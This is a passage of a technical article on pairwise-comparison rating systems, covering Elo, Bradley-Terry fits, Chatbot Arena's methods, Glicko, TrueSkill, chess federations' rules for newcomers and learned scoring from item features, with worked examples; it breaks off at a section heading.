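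Stochastic gradient ascent improves a fit by taking one observation at a time and moving each parameter by its slope times a small step size $\eta$. Here that means adding $\eta(S_A-p)$ to *A*'s score and subtracting it from *B*'s, which is the Elo update with $K=\eta C$. A $K$ of 32 therefore corresponds to $\eta=32/173.7\approx 0.184$ in log odds. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the usual range of $\eta$ as 0.06 to 0.23, or a $K$ of 10 to 40.

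### Why the order of results matters

Suppose *A* and *B* both start at 1500, with $K=32$. *A*'s expected result is 0.5, so winning the first comparison raises *A* to 1516 and lowers *B* to 1484. *B* wins the second comparison. *A*'s expected result for that comparison is 0.546, so *A* loses $32\times0.546\approx17.5$ points and *B* gains the same amount. *B* ends near 1501.5 and *A* near 1498.5, although each has won once. If *B* had won first and *A* second, *A* would have ended ahead.

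Elo also differs from a full fit on longer records. If *A* wins three comparisons and then loses one, the ratings end 48 points apart, or 63 if the loss comes first. A full fit gives the most probable gap for a 3-1 record, which is $\ln 3$, or 191 points. Elo's gaps are smaller because it takes one limited step per comparison, so after four comparisons the ratings are still close to where they started.

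Even a very long record doesn't make the ratings settle if $K$ stays fixed. Take two equally good items that only ever meet each other. Each comparison pushes the gap up or down by about $\eta$ and also pulls it back towards zero by a fraction $\eta/2$ of its size. These effects balance when the gap has a variance of

$$\frac{\eta^2}{1-(1-\eta/2)^2}\approx\eta .$$

For $K=32$, that is a standard deviation of 0.43 in log odds, or about 75 points. If two equally preferred items are rated 75 points apart, Elo predicts that the higher-rated one will be chosen 61% of the time. A smaller $K$ reduces the fluctuation but makes the ratings slower to recover from a bad start. The Stanford textbook notes that Elo converges to the maximum-likelihood scores if the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate.

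Chess ratings should depend somewhat on the order of games, because players improve and decline. Tang and colleagues computed Elo ratings from a year of online chess games in their real order and in 100 random orders. The real order gave clearly different ratings from the shuffled ones, which suggests that the sequence contains information. But the scores for a fixed set of images or essays should not depend on the order in which judges saw them.

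### Fitting all the comparisons at once

The alternative is to keep every comparison and minimise the total log-loss, which is called maximum likelihood. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks language models on questions about scientific literature, does this with an ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row with a 1 for the item shown first, a −1 for the item shown second and zeros elsewhere, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. The order of the rows doesn't affect the scores. In the example above, *A* and *B* get equal scores after one win each.

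The disadvantage is that the best-fitting scores are not always finite. An item that has never lost has no finite best score, but excluding unbeaten and winless items is not enough. For example, suppose the members of two chess clubs play many games within their own clubs, and the first club wins every game between the clubs. Every player may have both won and lost, but raising all the first club's scores by the same amount always improves the fit, however high they already are.

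Lester Ford found the exact condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Finite scores exist, and are unique once the zero of the scale is fixed, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. The chess example fails this condition because no arrow leads from the second club back to the first. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can only check the condition after seeing the results. Collecting enough comparisons makes it likely to hold, and it is easier to meet when the items are not too far apart in quality.

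Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a procedure for analysing the data even when the condition fails, with some estimated probabilities equal to 0 or 1. Most people would rather not conclude that a win is certain because it has happened every time so far. They can add a penalty to the log-loss and minimise

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

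Adding this penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that the scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. An infinite score would have an infinite penalty, so the best scores are always finite. With $\lambda=1$, a single win puts *A* 117 points above *B*, which gives *A* a predicted 66% chance of beating *B*. Ten wins out of ten put *A* 370 points above, which raises the chance to 89%. The penalty also fixes the zero of the scale, because shifting all the scores away from an average of zero adds to the penalty without improving the fit. The choice of $\lambda$ matters most for items with few comparisons, and an item with none gets a score of 0.

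### How many comparisons, and which pairs

Without a penalty, scores are finite only if every item wins at least once and loses at least once, so $N$ items need at least $N$ comparisons. A ring in which each item beats the next achieves this minimum, but the resulting scores would be worthless. Random pairing needs more comparisons because it leaves some items out by chance. It takes about $\tfrac12N\ln N$ random comparisons for every item to appear at least once, or roughly 3,500 for 1,000 items.

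The number needed for useful scores depends on the gaps one wants to detect. One comparison between evenly matched items contributes $p(1-p)=1/4$ of a unit of statistical information about their gap. If each item takes part in $m$ comparisons with random opponents of similar quality, the standard error of the gap between two items is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{m}} .$$

Each item needs about $m\approx200$ comparisons for a 70-point gap, where the better item wins 60% of the time, to be twice its standard error. Each comparison involves two items, so the total is about $100N$, or 5,000 comparisons for 50 items and 100,000 for 1,000 items. For a 200-point gap, about $12N$ is enough. The total grows in proportion to the number of items, even though the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and most pairs never need to be compared. Estimating every gap this precisely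 at the same time takes somewhat more comparisons.

Which pairs people compare can matter as much as how many. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of the smallest error any method could guarantee, but that this error depends on the choice of pairs. One can picture each comparison as a one-ohm resistor connecting two items. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), the main term in the error bound for the gap between two items' ratings grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between the items, with resistors weighted to allow for uneven matches. For evenly matched items, the variance of the estimated gap is about four times the resistance.

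Suppose people make 990 comparisons among 100 equally good items. If they compare only neighbours in a line, each pair ten times, the resistance between the two ends is $99/10=9.9$ ohms, and the standard error of the rating gap between those ends is about 1,100 points. If they instead compare one common reference item ten times with each of the others, the standard error of the gap between any two of those others is about 155 points. With random pairs, it is roughly 110 points.

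Near-even comparisons are also the most informative. When one item is preferred 90% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09, about a third of its value for an even pair. It is sensible to start with random pairs, then compare items with similar scores more often while still comparing some distant ones. Without those distant comparisons, the pairs would increasingly form a line of neighbours.

### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo

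Chatbot Arena used Elo when it opened in May 2023. Seven months later, LMSYS, the research group that founded it, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) why it was switching to a maximum-likelihood fit. The Elo ratings varied considerably, and it was hard to find a $K$ that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. LMSYS had been averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which stabilised them, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included the variation caused by order.

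Elo's advantages were also of little use to the Arena. Chess federations need a rule that players worldwide can apply one game at a time and that tracks changes in their strength. The Arena had every vote in one place, and most of its language models did not change. The new fit counted a tie as half a win for each side and produced almost the same ranking, with intervals that better reflected the number of votes for each model.

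Treating models as fixed is a problem when companies update a model without changing its name. LMSYS therefore began to rate versions separately, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 while the June version scored 1152. People could have preferred the March version, but the Arena's users might also have changed between the two versions, and the March version had never faced the newest competitors. LMSYS therefore put the March version back online to collect new votes.

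The site is now run by the company Arena, formerly LMArena, and still uses a Bradley-Terry fit. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points if its opponents' scores are well known and the matches are fairly even. The company samples new and leading models more often, then corrects for this by giving less weight to comparisons that appear often. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* acknowledges that this weighting widens the confidence intervals. Arena now also reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given those intervals.

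Arena says that the weights keep the scores unbiased however it samples the models. The weights help because the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong, which makes the fitted scores depend on how often each pair of models is compared. If it were exactly right, the scores would approach the correct values without weights, under any sampling that connected all the models through comparisons. Weights cannot replace missing comparisons, such as those between a retired model and its successors.

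In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that in 1.8 million votes, comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. Two near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details alone. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The top of the leaderboard is more fragile because the leading scores are so close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model comes first.

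### Does Elo assume too much?

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that it does. A single rating per player implies that log odds add up, so that the log odds of *A* against *C* equal those of *A* against *B* plus those of *B* against *C*. Their counterexample has the same form as Xing's three items: player 1 beats both others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. With equal numbers of games, the fitted ratings follow the average win rates, so player 2 wrongly comes out on top whenever

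$$\frac{(1-\gamma)+\delta}{2}>\gamma,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta>3\gamma-1 .$$

Xing's values, $\gamma=0.6$ and $\delta=0.88$, meet this condition.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. When the players have a clear order, the prediction is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\big(v_iv_j(u_i-u_j)\big).$$

This can reproduce Xing's three items exactly. For instance, *A* could have strength 4.05 and consistency 0.1, *B* strength 1.34 and consistency 1.49, and *C* strength 0 and consistency 1. *A* is the strongest but wins by small margins. A more general version can also represent cycles.

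To test the method, they hid 20% of the entries in tables of win probabilities for many games and predicted them from the rest. On an artificial, entirely cyclic game, Elo's mean squared error was 0.079 and their method's was 0.0000026. On a half-cyclic mixture, giving each player one strength and one consistency reduced the error only from Elo's 0.036 to 0.034, but doubling the number of parameters reduced it to 0.0025. On tables from real games played by computers, the improvement was largest for games with strong cycles, such as a simplified form of poker.

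These tables give a win probability for each pair, which is far more information than most rating systems have. Tang and colleagues instead used records of individual results from seven games and from Chatbot Arena. They first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model was true. They split each dataset in half, estimated ratings from one half, and checked whether those ratings improved a new Bradley-Terry fit to the other half, which they would not do if the model were true. The test rejected the model for six datasets, and a variant designed for dense data rejected it for Hearthstone and the Arena. With up to millions of results, such tests can detect very small departures from the model, so rejection alone is weak evidence that the model predicts badly.

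They then predicted each result from the earlier ones. The table shows the average log-loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. TrueSkill is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and, like Bertrand and colleagues' method, can represent cycles. "Pairwise" uses only the past results between the same two players.

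| Dataset | Results per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
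| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

In the six sparser datasets, a method with a single rating per player made the best predictions. However, Elo2k was better than plain Elo at Go and slightly better at chess, where TrueSkill beat both.

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss in two. One part is the loss of the best fixed scores chosen with hindsight, which is high when the model is wrong. The other part, called *regret*, is the extra loss from learning the scores along the way. For Elo with $N$ players and $T$ results, the average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false and players' strengths change. Four times as many results per player therefore halve the bound. More flexible models can fit better in hindsight, but they have more numbers to learn. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 2,862 chess-variant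 players who had at least 10,000 games each, Elo2k ended with a lower average loss than Elo. In the Arena data, extra numbers did not help even with thousands of votes per model, because a single score already fitted almost as well.

The guarantee requires steps that shrink over time, which the experiments also used, so it does not cover a chess federation's fixed $K$. Within that limit, the two papers are compatible. Bertrand and colleagues are right that additivity is false, but correcting for this takes more data than most items get. With fewer than a few hundred comparisons per item, I expect a single rating to predict about as well as any more elaborate model that uses only results.

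Good average predictions do not guarantee a correct ranking, however. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a clear order, in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 loses 99% of its games against the champion and wins 70% against player 4. Even with unlimited data, the fit puts player 3 far above player 2 and predicts that player 3 would win 98% of games between them, when the true figure is 40%. If every pair had met equally often, the ranking would have been correct.

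## Setting the score of an item that has not been compared

All the methods in the previous section estimate scores from comparison results, and a new item has none. A rating system still has to give it a starting score, which the first comparison then updates. In the running example, A's win over B moves A from 1500 to 1516 and B to 1484. Answer C, the light rewording of A, enters at 1500 and so ranks between them. Any other new answer would also enter at 1500, regardless of its quality.

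A default score is a prior, meaning a guess about an item's quality before there are any results. Its accuracy matters, and so does the amount of evidence needed to override it. In Elo, the starting rating is the guess, and the constant $K$ controls how fast results replace it.

### How long a default lasts

Suppose that an item enters at 1500 but is truly worth 1900, and that its opponents are all correctly rated at 1500. It wins 91% of its comparisons. With $K=32$, it gains 16 points if it wins the first one and loses 16 if it doesn't, so the average change is

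$$32\times(0.909-0.5)\approx 13 \text{ points}.$$

The gains then shrink, because the item's predicted chance of winning rises with its rating. On average the item needs about 25 comparisons to reach 1700 and nearly 60 to reach 1800.

The item's rating rises faster if every opponent has the same rating as the item's current one. It then takes about 18 comparisons to reach 1700 and 34 to reach 1800. At 1700, for example, the item beats 1700-rated opponents 76% of the time when the ratings predict 50%, a gap of 26 percentage points, compared with a gap of 15 points against 1500-rated opponents, which it beats 91% of the time when the ratings predict 76%. Once the rating is close to its true value, the error halves about every 15 comparisons.

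When each item appears in only one comparison, as most answers do in the data for training language models, the rating stays close to the default for good. Chess federations use a larger $K$ for newcomers, so that their ratings move faster without unsettling everyone else's. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets it at 40 until a player has completed events with at least 30 games, and at 20 after that for most adults. (It falls to 10 for good once a player reaches 2400.)

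### Priors as imaginary games

FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating from their results instead of assigning a fixed starting rating. It waits until the newcomer has played at least five games against rated opponents, which can be spread over up to 26 months, and uses all the results together. Because no finite rating best fits a record of only wins, FIDE adds two hypothetical draws against opponents rated 1800 to every newcomer's results.

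Suppose a newcomer wins five games out of five against opponents with an average rating of 1600. With the two imaginary opponents, the average becomes

$$R_a=\frac{5\times1600+2\times1800}{7}\approx1657 .$$

The two draws add one point to the score, which makes it 6 out of 7, or about 86%. FIDE's table converts 86% into a rating difference of 309 points, so the newcomer's first rating is $1657+309=1966$. Without the imaginary games, the score would be 100%, for which the table gives a notional difference of 800 points. The rating would then be 2400, which FIDE's cap on first ratings would reduce to 2200.

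The imaginary games also affect newcomers with ordinary results. Someone who scores 50% in five games against 1600-rated opponents gets 1657, because the imaginary 1800-rated opponents raise the average. The same percentage over 18 games gives 1620. The default was 200 points too high for this player, and 10% of that error remains because two of the 20 games in the calculation are imaginary. With Elo at $K=32$, about 43% of a starting error would remain after 18 even matches.

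Imaginary games are a way of writing down a prior in units that are easy to understand. In a Bradley-Terry fit, two draws have the same effect as one win and one loss. If $m$ is the score that corresponds to 1800, they add

$$-\ln\sigma(s-m)-\ln\sigma(m-s)$$

to the log-loss of a newcomer with score $s$. The curvature of this expression at $s=m$ is 1/2. It therefore acts much like the penalty from the previous section with $\lambda=1/2$, centred on 1800, which is a normal prior with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ in log odds, or 246 points. FIDE's method of averaging the opponents is only an approximation to such a fit, but a good one here: a full fit to the five wins and two draws gives about 1986.

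FIDE has applied these rules since March 2024. None of the Council and General Assembly decisions that FIDE (2026) listed between April and September changes the rule for newcomers.

### Storing the uncertainty

A single rating cannot distinguish an item that has scored 1500 over hundreds of comparisons from one that arrived a minute ago. The statistician Mark Glickman dealt with this in the 1990s by storing a second number, the *rating deviation* (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the update rules for this system, which he called Glicko, together with a later extension. Leaving out the advantage of playing white, the rules for a single game are

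$$\frac{1}{RD'^2}=\frac{1}{RD^2}+q^2g^2E(1-E),\qquad r'=r+q\,g\,RD'^2\,(S-E).$$

Here $r$ is the rating, $S$ the result, $E$ the expected result and $q=\ln 10/400$. A dash marks a value after the game. The factor $g$ is close to 1 if the opponent's rating is reliable and smaller if it is not:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2RD_{\text{opp}}^2/\pi^2}} .$$

The left-hand rule adds the information from the game to the existing information, so the RD goes down after every game. The right-hand rule is the Elo update with $K$ replaced by $q\,g\,RD'^2$, so a player with a large RD has a large $K$.

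For example, a newcomer with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 250 beats an established player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50. The newcomer's effective $K$ is 236, so the newcomer gains 118 points and their RD falls to 204. The established player loses fewer than 6 points, partly because their rating was already reliable and partly because losing to an opponent with an uncertain rating is weak evidence about their strength. With Elo and $K=32$, each rating would have moved by 16 points.

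Glickman also estimated the best default from data. For a contest on predicting chess results, he searched for the settings that best predicted three months of games from the ratings before them. The best starting rating for unrated players was 1946, with an RD of 250. This rating is well above 1500 because a default should match the typical newcomer in the data, and these newcomers were fairly strong. The RD is less certain, because the search gave exactly the same value for two groups of rated players, which might mean that it reached a limit.

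A default rating can also be wrong and have an RD that is too small. Glicko-Boost handles this by increasing a player's RD when their results in a month are much better than expected, then recalculating the rating. In Glickman's invented tournament, a player rated 2075 does so well that the system raises their RD from 120 to 153, which gives them a final rating of 2330 instead of 2265.

US Chess, the American federation, measures uncertainty by counting games. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set

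$$K=\frac{800}{N'+m},$$

where $m$ is the number of games in the current event and $N'$ is the effective number of earlier games. In a four-game event, $K$ is 80 for a player with 6 effective games and about 15 for one with 50. The effective number has a ceiling that depends on the rating. A player rated 1700 never counts as having more than 20 games, however many they have played, so the ratings of weaker players keep changing fairly quickly.

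### Ranking by a cautious estimate

Microsoft built TrueSkill to rate players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, represent the system's belief about each player's skill as a normal distribution. On Xbox Live, a newcomer's distribution has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.3. Each result moves a player's mean in proportion to their own variance. If a newcomer beats an established player with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1, the newcomer's mean rises by about 5.4 and the other player's falls by less than 0.1. (These figures, and those below, ignore draws and changes in skill over time.)

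The service ranks players by the mean minus three standard deviations, a level that the player's true skill almost certainly exceeds. Newcomers therefore start at $25-3\times25/3=0$. An established player with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 21 and ranks far above them, despite the lower mean. This keeps lucky beginners off the top of the leaderboard.

It makes less difference at the bottom. If A, B and C all start with TrueSkill's defaults and A beats B, then A's mean rises to 29.2 and B's falls to 20.8, while both standard deviations fall to 7.2. The cautious scores are 7.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.8 for B. C, which nobody has compared, still ranks above B, but only just, because the comparison lowered both B's mean and its uncertainty.

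A cautious score, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, suits decisions where a mistake has serious consequences, such as publishing a ranking or choosing an answer to show to users. It is a poor guide to what to compare next, because it puts the least-known items last. Adding the multiple instead favours items that might turn out to be very good.

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on thousands of games from a trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%, and in games between small teams Elo was slightly better. The gap in one-against-one games was larger when each system predicted the 20% of games that the other rated closest. Elo was then wrong 40.6% of the time and TrueSkill 30.8%. Many of the games that Elo rated as close were therefore uneven, which matters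 for a service meant to find people fair opponents. For two of the best players in another mode, TrueSkill came close to their final skill after about ten games, while Elo took much longer.

### Defaults that use what is known about the item

So far, every newcomer has had the same prior. But a rating system often has some information about a newcomer that it can use to make a better guess at its score.

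US Chess runs six rating systems, for slow, quick and blitz chess played over the board or online. Under Glickman and Doan's rules, a player who first enters one of them starts with a weighted average of their ratings in the other five, FIDE's system and the Canadian one, where those exist. Each weight is expressed as a number of games and shrinks as the rating goes out of date. The weight is at most 10 games for a rating in slow over-the-board chess, for a FIDE rating above 2000, and for an over-the-board quick or blitz rating when the player enters the online version of the same system, and at most 5 games for any other rating.

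In their worked example, a 20-year-old enters the online blitz system with three ratings from over-the-board chess. Her slow rating of 1759 would count for 10 games if it were fresh, but it is almost two and a half years old and counts for 5.98. Her quick rating of 1643 counts for 2.74 games and her blitz rating of 1658 for 4.15. Her starting rating is

$$\frac{5.98\times1759+2.74\times1643+4.15\times1658}{5.98+2.74+4.15}\approx1702 ,$$

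and the system treats it as if it rested on 10 games, the maximum.

For players with at most eight games, US Chess uses the starting rating $R_0$ in the form of imaginary games too. The new rating $R$ is the solution of

$$N'P(R,R_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(R,R_i)=\frac{N'}{2}+S ,$$

where $S$ is the score in the event, $R_i$ are the opponents' ratings and $P(R,R_i)$ is the expected result, which here is simply $0.5+(R-R_i)/800$, kept between 0 and 1. The player has, in effect, drawn $N'$ games against an opponent rated $R_0$. Take someone with a starting rating of 1500 worth five games, who wins five out of five against 1600-rated opponents. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, the equation gives 1750. A newcomer with the same results and no earlier rating gets 2000.

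If someone has no other rating, US Chess estimates one from their age, at 50 points per year up to age 26 and 1300 for anyone older. A ten-year-old therefore starts at 500. US Chess counts this estimate as zero games of evidence. It mostly matters for calculating the ratings of a newcomer's opponents, and in events where nearly everyone is unrated. For that calculation only, US Chess gives it the weight of one game. Otherwise, a group of newcomers who played only each other would have nothing to fix the level of their ratings. Glickman's page *US Chess Ratings* describes the July 2025 version of these rules as current.

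*TrueSkill 2* (2018), Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, also uses a player's experience, their skill in other game modes, whether they play in a squad, how many opponents they kill and how often they quit. It predicted the results of past Halo 5 matches with 68% accuracy, compared with 52% for TrueSkill. Better starting scores probably explain only part of this improvement, because information such as kill counts also helps to rate people who have played for a long time.

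Suppose a player's skills in two modes follow a joint normal distribution with the same standard deviation in each and a correlation of $\rho$. Knowing the player's skill in one mode then helps predict their skill in the other, unless $\rho$ is zero. If the player is known to be $d$ points above average in one mode, the best guess for the other is $\rho d$ points above average, and the standard deviation of that guess is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times what it would be without this information. With a correlation of 0.8, a player who is 200 points above average in one mode should start 160 points above average in the other, with 60% of the usual standard deviation.

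These systems have features of both ratings and learned models. A rule that gives 50 points per year of age is a function that computes a score from a description, though the description is a single number. Glickman's fitted default also allows a weak form of *transfer*, a change in one item's score caused by comparisons between other items. If past newcomers had won more games, he would have estimated a higher default, and all later newcomers would start higher by the same amount. The default in an ordinary Elo system cannot move C's score towards A's because the two answers have similar wording. A function of their embeddings can do this, and with enough comparisons it can also learn which features matter instead of relying on a committee to choose them.

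### What happens when the default is wrong

AI developers often copy the starting ratings used in chess. Google's AI co-scientist, which uses language models to propose research hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament, starts each new hypothesis at 1200. Comparisons of language models commonly start at 1000 or 1500. The choice makes no difference if all the items start together, because only the gaps between ratings matter.

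Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated a system of this kind for ranking texts by how biased they are. All 1,000 texts started at a default score of 1500, with $K=32$. After 24 rounds, or 12,000 comparisons, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.92. The default was harmless because it was the same for every text and every text was compared equally often.

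The default score affects the ranking when items arrive at different times. If the best items in a pool have reached 1600 after many comparisons, an equally good new item that enters at 1200 ranks below them until it has won repeatedly. If the default is above the pool's average, a new item outranks many established ones before anybody has judged it. A rating system can avoid this by leaving new items out of the published ranking until they have enough comparisons. FIDE requires five games, and Arena requires 1,000 votes.

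A bad default can last much longer if the ratings also determine which items people compare next. Suppose people compare only the ten highest-rated items. A default that is too low may never be corrected, because nobody compares new items that enter below the top ten and their ratings never change. A default that is too high tends to be corrected after some wasted comparisons, because people compare new items that enter the top ten straight away and the poor ones soon drop out.

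Haak and Schaer tried a less drastic way of saving comparisons. After several ordinary rounds, their system repeatedly dropped a fixed share of the texts at both ends of the ranking, where the order seemed clear, and concentrated on the middle. The best version waited eight rounds before dropping any texts, then dropped 20% at a time. It needed the equivalent of 4,759 comparisons instead of 12,000, and the correlation fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. Waiting lets each text's score move away from its default. A text that joined after dropping began would need its own waiting period.

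They also found that pairing texts with similar scores worked better than pairing them at random in every simulated setting, which is expected if near-even comparisons are the most informative. But a new item would be paired with items that score close to the default, so its first opponents will be well matched only if the default is roughly right. A system that stores uncertainty can find suitable opponents sooner because its early updates are larger.

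The default also affects the ratings of the other items. Elo comparisons don't change the total number of points in a pool, but each new item adds its default to that total. Suppose ten hypotheses have correct ratings that average 1200. Ten worse ones, whose correct ratings would average 1100 on the same scale, then join at 1200. After many comparisons, the gaps between ratings will be about right, but all 20 ratings will be about 50 points too high. The best hypothesis will have gained 50 points only because its new competitors were worse. If the new hypotheses were better than the old ones, the ratings would drift down instead and hide the improvement. The leader's rating is therefore poor evidence of whether such a system is making progress.

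Chess has a similar problem, because players improve. If every game only moves points from one player to another, a child who enters at 600 and quits at 1600 has taken 1,000 points from other players. On his ratings page, Glickman reports that the ratings of American players aged 35 to 45 generally fell during the 1990s, and suggests that this may be a sign of such deflation. The current US Chess rules add points to the pool through a bonus for unusually good results. A player with 20 effective games who wins all four games of an event, when the expected score was two, gains 67 points from the normal update and a bonus of 47 that no other player loses. FIDE instead protects its established players by ignoring their games against unrated opponents when it updates their ratings.

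In systems that store uncertainty, the average score can change even if nobody joins or leaves, because a losing newcomer's score falls by more than the opponent's rises. Herbrich and colleagues found that the distribution of all players' skills shifted below the starting distribution when newcomers kept losing their first few games. The shift disappeared after they reset the skills and matched players more closely by skill.

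Refitting the scores to all the comparisons at once removes the effect of when each item arrived, but someone still has to choose the zero of the scale. If the average score is fixed at 1500, adding weak items raises the scores of all the others. To compare scores over time, it is better to keep a fixed set of old items in the pool and hold their average constant.

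## Learning a score from an item's description

A learned scoring function works like US Chess's age rule for newcomers, except that it estimates the points for each feature from comparisons and can use many features at once.

### A weighted sum of features

Suppose each item has a description $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, a list of $d$ numbers called features. The simplest learned scoring function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

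$$f(x)=w\cdot x=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d .$$

In *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, Springall (1973) extended this idea to paired comparisons and applied it to food testing. A response surface is a function that relates things an experimenter can control, such as a biscuit's ingredients, to how people respond.

Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry model gives

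$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sigma(w\cdot x_a-w\cdot x_b)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_a-x_b)\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two descriptions. Each comparison becomes one row of data, the winner's features minus the loser's, and the fitted coefficients are the weights. As Sun and colleagues note, the weights then give any new item a score from its description, before anyone compares it.

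The model is linear in the weights, but the features can be anything. If people like some sugar in a biscuit but not too much, the features can include both the amount of sugar $x$ and its square. Weights of 4 and −1 then give the score $4x-x^2$, which is highest at $x=2$.

A linear model also has far fewer numbers to estimate. For 1,000 recipes with 10 features each, it has 10 weights, while a rating system has 999 independent score differences. But a linear model always gives two items with the same features the same score. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* illustrates this with citations between four journals, treating each citation as a win for the cited journal. The only feature is the journal's country. American journals score 1.27 below British ones, so the model predicts that a British journal wins 78% of the citations between the two countries. The deviance, a measure of misfit, falls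 from 1,925 with equal scores to 1,139 with this one feature. A correct model would leave a deviance of about 5, so there must be large differences that country doesn't capture, presumably between journals from the same country.

### How one comparison changes every score

Suppose someone prefers $a$ to $b$, and the model gave this choice a probability of $p=\sigma(f(a)-f(b))$. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the weights is $(1-p)(x_a-x_b)$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the weights to

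$$w+\eta(1-p)(x_a-x_b).$$

Every item's score depends on these weights, including the score of an item $c$ that took no part in the comparison. Its score changes by

$$\Delta f(c)=\eta(1-p)\,[\,x_c\cdot x_a-x_c\cdot x_b\,].$$

The dot product $x_c\cdot x_a$ is large when $c$ and $a$ have large values in the same features, so it works as a measure of similarity. Writing it as $k(c,a)$ gives

$$\Delta f(c)=\eta(1-p)\,[\,k(c,a)-k(c,b)\,].$$

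The factor $1-p$ measures how surprising the choice was, as in Elo. The bracket makes an item's score rise if the item is more similar to the winner than to the loser, and fall if it is more similar to the loser.

In the running example, the embeddings are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.9, 0.1). If all the weights start at zero, the predicted probability that A beats B is 0.5. With a step size of 1, A's win changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5), so A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5. Nobody has compared C, but its similarity is 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and its score becomes

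$$1\times(1-0.5)\times(0.9-0.1)=0.40 .$$

If A beats B again, the choice is less surprising, and A's score rises to 0.77 and C's to 0.62. Each time, C's score rises 80% as much as A's.

An item with the embedding (0.5, 0.5) would stay at 0, because it is equally similar to both answers. More generally, anything that A and B have in common cancels out of the bracket, so if both answers discuss the same topic, the comparison doesn't change any weight that depends only on the topic.

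The winner's score always rises relative to the loser's, by $\eta(1-p)$ times the squared distance between their embeddings. But both scores can still move in the same direction. If A had beaten C in the first comparison, A's score would have risen by 0.05 and C's by 0.04. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the winner's score falls. In a linear model, scaling all the embeddings to the same length keeps the winner's score from falling and the loser's from rising in any single step, because no item can then be more similar to another item than to itself.

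### Elo as the case without similarity

Now replace the embeddings with one indicator per item: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The similarity between any two different items is 0, and each item's similarity to itself is 1. After A beats B, the formula gives

$$\Delta f(A)=\eta(1-p),\qquad \Delta f(B)=-\eta(1-p),\qquad \Delta f(C)=0 .$$

This is the Elo update. A's weight is its rating, and C stays at its default score. The step size of 1 in the example corresponds to a $K$ of about 174, which is much larger than the values chess federations use.

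The same is true of a full fit to all the comparisons, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as logistic regression on differences between such indicators. Fageot and colleagues point out that, with the usual penalty on large scores, C's score stays at zero even if C closely resembles an item with a high score.

The advantage Kirchner claimed for his network over Elo therefore requires nonzero similarity between different items. A neural network can provide that, but so can a linear model with two features.

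### Similarity that fades with distance

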